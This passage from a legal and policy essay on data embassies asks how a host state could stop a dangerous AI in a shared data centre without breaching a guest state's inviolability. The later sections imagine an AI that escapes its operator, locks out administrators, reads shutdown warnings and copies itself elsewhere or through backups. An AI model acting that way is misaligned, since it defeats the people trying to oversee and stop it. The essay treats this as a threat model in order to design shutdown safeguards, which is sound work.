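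The dispute matters most if X erases the disks and leaves the building standing. If X bombs the building, the rules apply because servers are undisputedly tangible. But under Israel's position, the contents of G's disks might add almost nothing to the harm that X has to weigh. G would have a stronger argument if it pointed to the consequences of losing access to the data. Schöndorf thought that cutting power to a military airfield could qualify as an attack if it was expected to make an aircraft crash. The same reasoning would apply if X expected patients to die because hospitals couldn't reach G's register. He also said that armed forces must consider the danger to civilians in every military operation, even those that aren't attacks.

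X couldn't easily claim that such harm was unforeseeable. A 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg knocked out more than 3.6 million webpages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). After the Gulf strikes, banks reported outages and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Abuwasel reports that the strikes critically impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once, so even customers with copies in two zones could have been cut off.

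### A decision by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can set aside the treaty with G, which neither X nor H can do alone. Under the UN Charter, if the council finds a threat to international peace, it may order measures that all member states must carry out. Article 41 lists the interruption of postal, radio "and other means of communication" among the measures short of force, so an order to disconnect a data center would not go far beyond what the Charter already names. Article 42 allows military action if those measures aren't enough.

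Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. If the council ordered H to close P's building, H would have to obey, and G couldn't hold it responsible for breaking its treaty promise of a working room. The article mentions agreements but not customary law, so G might argue that its claim based on sovereignty survives. Many lawyers think that the council's binding decisions override custom as well.

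Much would depend on the resolution's wording. If it only required H to stop the AI, H could comply by isolating the AI company's servers and still keep every promise to G. Article 103 would not release H from those promises, because they would not conflict with the resolution. If the resolution authorised X to use "all necessary means", the usual phrase for force, X could act without H's consent, but it would have to defend a strike on the whole building as necessary. The council could also protect G's interests in the text, for example by requiring a final copy of the register before the power is cut.

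The UN Security Council would have to agree first, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The AI company or the provider could easily come from one of those five countries, and its government may not want the council to close the building.

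## Can an agreement protect the data and still let an AI in the same building be stopped?

An agreement could protect the data and still let an AI be stopped if it had separate rules for shutting down a machine and for reading what is on it. The host state would promise never to open, copy or seize the guest state's files, but it would keep the right to cut the machines' power or network connections in a defined emergency. Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia, Monaco and the Red Cross don't make that distinction clearly. The distinction matters more as governments extend protection to commercial data centers, where a dangerous AI could be running inside the protected space.

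### Protection for commercial sites

Luxembourg's agreements cover two governments and a humanitarian organization. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia want to attract investment in data centers, so their schemes also cover private companies. Yeong calls this the developmental model, in contrast to Estonia's security model.

*Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Bahrain Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) lets foreign law, courts and authorities take the place of Bahrain's own for cloud services provided to "Foreign Parties", which need not be governments. Bahrain approves this provider by provider, and Switzerland is one of the countries whose law can apply, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Published accounts of the decree deal with jurisdiction over content and mention no ban on entering a building or cutting its power, so Bahrain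 could probably still close a data center whose contents are under Swiss law.

Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Despite its title, it contains no rules on AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. It would create protected "hubs", each of which can be a whole data center or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). A hub could therefore share a building with an AI company. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by January 2026, and ComplexDiscovery still described it as a draft in May.

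The draft has three models. In a private hub, a treaty lets a foreign government run its own systems under its own law. In an extended hub, a private operator runs systems for itself or its subscribers under the law of a country that has a treaty with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider serves foreign customers, and the law of a foreign state approved by Saudi Arabia governs their content, even without a treaty. The table compares the schemes. Its information on the Saudi hubs comes from O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

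| Scheme | Who could run an AI there | When the host may step in |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's room in Luxembourg | Estonia | It may enter in a fire or another emergency that could endanger safety |
| Bahrain's designated data centers | Customers of approved providers | Unclear, since foreign authorities have jurisdiction over the content |
| Saudi private hub | The guest government | It may enter for critical threats such as fire or a national emergency |
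| Saudi extended hub | A private operator and its subscribers | Unclear, though the operator may get privileges like those of a private hub |
| Saudi virtual hub | Customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | It may intervene when an activity threatens Saudi national interests |

G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, also wants foreign governments to put their data in "digital embassies" on its infrastructure, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). It presents this as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where energy and land cost more, but it has a commercial interest in the plan because it has massive data centers to fill. Two months after Semafor's report, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which suggests that a government moving its registers there would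 exchange one risk for another. G42 also can't grant immunity, because only the UAE government can promise that its police will stay out.

The UAE may also become a guest by storing a copy of its data in India. Mint's *India in talks for data embassies, UAE first in queue* reported in January 2025 that India was discussing such an arrangement with several countries and that talks with the UAE were at an advanced stage. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the talks produced an agreement.

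Gartner's 15% forecast for 2029 would mean rapid growth from the few existing data embassy agreements. IT-Online's summary doesn't give the number of nations in volatile regions or explain how Gartner arrived at 15%. If there were 60 such nations, 15% would mean nine agreements. Gartner sells advice on technology, so it benefits when governments take an interest in a new product. Its forecast is better evidence that consultants are promoting data embassies than that governments will sign agreements to set them up.

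### When the AI is inside the protected space

So far in the invented case, the dangerous AI has run on servers that don't belong to guest state G. Suppose instead that G runs its own AI in its protected room in P's building, and that this AI is breaking into state X's systems.

Article 6 of the Estonian text in the Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) treats "all data and information systems" that Estonia stores in the room as its archives. An AI model that Estonia stored there would fit that description, because it is a large file of numbers with software to run it. It would have the same protection as a land register, so the police could not search or seize it.

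Article 7 bans uses that conflict with the agreement's purpose or with international law. The ban isn't limited to particular users, so it seems to cover an AI that has escaped G's control as well as one that G directs. But if G had lost control of the AI, it could argue that an accident on its servers broke no rule of international law and that hosting the system was a proper use of the room.

Even if H proved a breach, its police still could not enter. When a foreign government misuses an embassy, the host can send its diplomats home, but a server room has no diplomats to expel. H could end the agreement, but termination takes 24 months.

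If G has broken Article 7, H could take a countermeasure, which it couldn't do against an innocent guest. H could suspend its own promise to provide a working room and have P cut the power until G stops the AI, without anyone needing to enter. G might reply that countermeasures may not touch diplomatic archives, but Luxembourg has always maintained that the diplomatic convention doesn't apply to the Estonian site. The plan is legally sound only if G is at fault, and H may be unable to establish that during the attack.

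If G wants the AI stopped, its administrators can delete it or invite H in, and inviolability is no obstacle. If the AI has locked those administrators out, or nobody in G answers, H has to rely on the emergency exception, and it is unclear how far that exception applies when the danger is abroad. If G denies that the AI is causing the harm, H can't check without breaking its promise of inviolability.

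The Saudi draft would give a host more grounds to act. Guest countries would have to ensure that their hubs comply with international law and with restrictions on the use of technology, and cooperate with the Saudi authorities in supporting digital infrastructure, according to Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies*. But a private hub's immunities would cover its "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", as quoted by Pinsent Masons, and an AI is part of a technology stack. The Saudi cabinet could end the arrangement to protect national security, but the privileges would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. That is much shorter than Estonia's 24 months, but an AI that is breaking into hospitals could do a great deal of harm in that time.

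According to CMS, the draft suggests that extended hubs would get similar privileges, but the wording is unclear. If the final law grants those privileges, a private AI company could get state-like protection by operating under the law of a friendly government.

In a virtual hub, the danger is that nobody has the job of stopping the AI. O'Connell reports that foreign courts and authorities could order a provider to produce, disclose or preserve customers' content, but none of those orders would stop a program. Saudi authorities could intervene if the Kingdom's own interests were at risk, which they might not be if the AI were attacking only X. Yeong's doubts about whether a foreign state could enforce its law in Bahrain apply here too. He recommends that the two states sign an enforcement agreement with a procedure for helping each other gather evidence. The same agreement could name an official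 in each country who must act on a request to stop a program.

A more general solution is to treat an AI's files differently from its activity. The model, its data and G's registers would remain archives that H may not read, copy or remove. Running a program would not count as part of the archives, so H could stop the AI under the emergency clause without opening them. G would lose the service, but its data would stay secret. H and G could write this rule into their treaty in two sentences, and it would apply equally to an AI in G's room and to one next door.

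### What the texts settle and what they omit

Three partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, list what a data embassy treaty should contain. Their list follows the Estonian agreement closely and, like that agreement, has no procedure for an emergency shutdown.

The table lists the points such a procedure would have to cover. Its column on the Red Cross agreement relies on the account by Raab-Gray and Marelli, the two Red Cross officials.

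| Point to settle | Estonian agreement | Red Cross agreement | Tony Blair Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which emergencies count | Fire and other emergencies that need immediate protective measures and could endanger safety, for entry only | Almost the same words | Set thresholds in advance for switching services to another site |
| Who declares one | Not stated | No rule described | Decide in advance who has authority in a crisis |
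| Notice to the guest | None | A warning about cyber operations, but none described for shutdowns | Agree on escalation procedures and points of contact |
| Order of shutdown steps | None | None described | None, though it recommends separating systems from one another |
| Failover first | None | None described | Name who may start it, and test it in joint exercises |
| Restoration | Priority for communications after force majeure | None described | Set acceptable downtime and agree on liability |

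The Tony Blair Institute comes closest to a full list, but it mainly addresses a guest whose systems at home have failed. Its thresholds determine when G may start running services abroad, not when H may turn them off. The institute recognises that a host must keep enough control to meet its own legal and security obligations, but does not explain how to reconcile that with a promise of non-interference. An article by the World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to settle how an arrangement works if somebody invokes emergency powers. A treaty between G and H would need to do so in detail.

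### Defining and declaring the emergency

A clause could define the emergency as one in which an AI is killing people or disabling essential services, or is about to, and its operator can't or won't stop it. The clause should also specify that harm in other countries counts, a point the Estonian text leaves open. The Saudi draft's "national emergency" seems to mean a danger to Saudi Arabia, so it would probably not cover the attack on X.

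The words "about to" are the hardest to agree on. A test based on damage already done, such as the 10 deaths or $100 million in the American bill, is easy to check, but H would have to wait for the damage. H could act sooner under a test based on expected damage, but G could not verify H's forecast. The agreement could let H disconnect G for a day on a credible forecast and require evidence of actual harm for a longer shutdown.

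The agreement also has to say who can declare an emergency. G can't have a veto, because the AI may be G's own. If H can decide alone and for as long as it likes, G has little protection. One compromise would let H declare an emergency alone, but the declaration would lapse after 72 hours unless an arbitrator both governments had appointed in advance extended it. The Estonian agreement's arbitration would be too slow, since just appointing the tribunal can take three months. A joint commission like Monaco's could meet sooner, but it consists of the two governments, which might not agree.

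The arrangement must also bind the provider, because P controls the switches and a treaty binds only G and H. The Baker Botts partners warn that some constitutions don't allow treaties to apply directly in domestic law, and that the host should settle this before any data arrives. H would therefore need a statute, a licence condition or a contract that obliges P to follow the treaty's procedure. Otherwise P could receive a government order to cut the power at once and have no legal reason to spare G's room.

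### Notice, order and failover

A warning helps G but can delay the rescue of X. H can avoid most of that delay by warning G when P starts the narrowest step, rather than after the narrower steps have failed. Suppose P starts at noon, tries to suspend the AI's account and then to isolate its servers, and cuts the building's network at 14:00 after both attempts fail. If G's second site needs six hours to take over and H doesn't warn G until 14:00, G's register is offline until 20:00. If H warns G at noon, the second site is ready at 18:00 and the outage lasts four hours. The earlier warning also gives G time to make a last copy before the cut, without delaying the rescue of X.

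H could spare G the outage by delaying the network cut until 18:00. At the invented rate of 5,000 lookups an hour, this would save 20,000 lookups but give the AI four more hours to attack X. If the AI is disabling hospitals, the delay isn't worth it. The agreement could therefore guarantee G an early warning and a short, fixed time for a last copy, but make G responsible for failover. G would then have a reason to pay for a second site that starts quickly, and a decision by G to save money wouldn't prolong the attack on X.

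The order of steps can also help. P could cut the building's internet connection first, leave G's private line open for the last copy, and switch off the power only when the copy is complete. The AI would keep running for a few more minutes, but it couldn't reach anyone outside.

This sequence is dangerous if the AI has got into G's servers. The AI could then escape over the open line, and the last copy might contain it. Failover could also spread the AI, because a second site that copies every change from the first would copy the AI too. In that case P should cut G's line with the rest, and G should start its second site from a backup that is older than the intrusion. G would lose the entries made since that backup, so the agreement should let G's administrators choose which one to use.

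The warning must travel by a channel the AI can't read. If G's ministry receives its email on servers in P's building, an AI that has broken into them could learn of the shutdown and copy itself elsewhere. It would be safer to warn two officials by telephone, on numbers that don't depend on the building.

Many of these problems disappear if G's room has its own power and network connections, because P can then shut down everything else and leave that room running. The Saudi draft requires a hub to be physically isolated, but the published summaries don't mention separate power. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, recommends strong physical and logical separation and regular failover drills. It promotes digital embassies as a source of AI computing power, and executives from G42 and Amazon's cloud business contributed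 to it, so it is unlikely to advise governments to avoid shared sites. A cautious guest could still avoid them by keeping its registers in a building that doesn't rent space for AI.

### Turning everything back on

An emergency clause should say when a shutdown must end as well as when it can begin. Luxembourg's duty to provide a working room implies that it must restore the room after a shutdown, but sets no deadline. A better clause would require H to reconnect G as soon as P has disconnected or removed the AI's equipment, even if the police are still investigating and the rest of the building is closed. If H can't restore the room within an agreed period, it should hand the disks to G's representative so that G can start again elsewhere.

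G will also want proof that nobody read or altered its data while the power was off. The World Economic Forum recommends logging every request by the host for access or disclosure and having an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the logs regularly. G's servers stop logging when they lose power, so the proof would also have to come from rack seals and cameras with their own power supply.

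The Tony Blair Institute wants agreements to cover liability but doesn't recommend who should pay. If H has to compensate G for every shutdown, it has a reason to choose the narrowest step, but also to hesitate while people in X are dying. H could pay G promptly and then recover the money from the AI company, though a company that has caused an international incident may have no money left. If the AI belongs to G, G should bear its own losses.

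### A hostile host and the pretext problem

The more clearly an agreement permits H to act in an emergency, the easier it is for a hostile H to claim one falsely. If H reports a fire, G's representative can ask to see the smoke, but the evidence of an AI emergency might be intelligence reports that H refuses to share. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a host in a trade dispute could use regulatory delays or compliance checks as leverage, and that it can be hard to tell a technical failure from a political act when systems stop abroad. Declaring an AI emergency would give H another form of leverage, especially over a guest whose live services run only in H.

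A clause that lets the host stop a dangerous AI has to be narrow, because many hosts will be under pressure from an ally or a domestic faction while still wanting to appear lawful. A broad clause would make it easier for them to give in. A government that has stopped caring about treaties doesn't need a clause, because it already controls the roads, the police and the power lines.

Leaving emergencies out of the agreement wouldn't protect G either. H would rely on presumed approval or a plea of necessity, and would decide for itself what those vague terms allow. A detailed clause would let G point to any step H skipped.

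G can also reduce what H would gain by abusing the clause. If the clause permits H to disconnect the room but not to enter it, H can't get access to the files by declaring a false emergency. If H enters anyway, it can't read the disks as long as they are encrypted and the keys are held only in G's own country. The World Economic Forum wants hosts to permit encryption in which no intermediary holds the keys, and the Tony Blair Institute lists control of the keys among the powers that a state should never hand over.

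These safeguards work best for backups, because a hostile host might copy a live register from the memory of a running machine. The World Economic Forum recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the building's operator can't easily read it. That makes theft harder, but H can still switch the service off to put pressure on G. G can defend against this by keeping a second site in another country, which leaves H with little leverage. The Tony Blair Institute also suggests two-way arrangements. If G hosted some of H's registers, H would have to consider what G might do in return.

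If the AI is in G's own room, the encryption that stops a hostile host from reading G's registers also stops an honest host from finding out whether G's AI is attacking X. H would have to infer this from the traffic leaving the room, or trust G. Independent inspectors could help by testing the AI before G installs it and reporting only whether it is safe to host. The World Economic Forum recommends matching safety evaluations to the sensitivity of the workload. But an AI that handles only public data can still be dangerous, so a host would do better to match them to what the AI can do.
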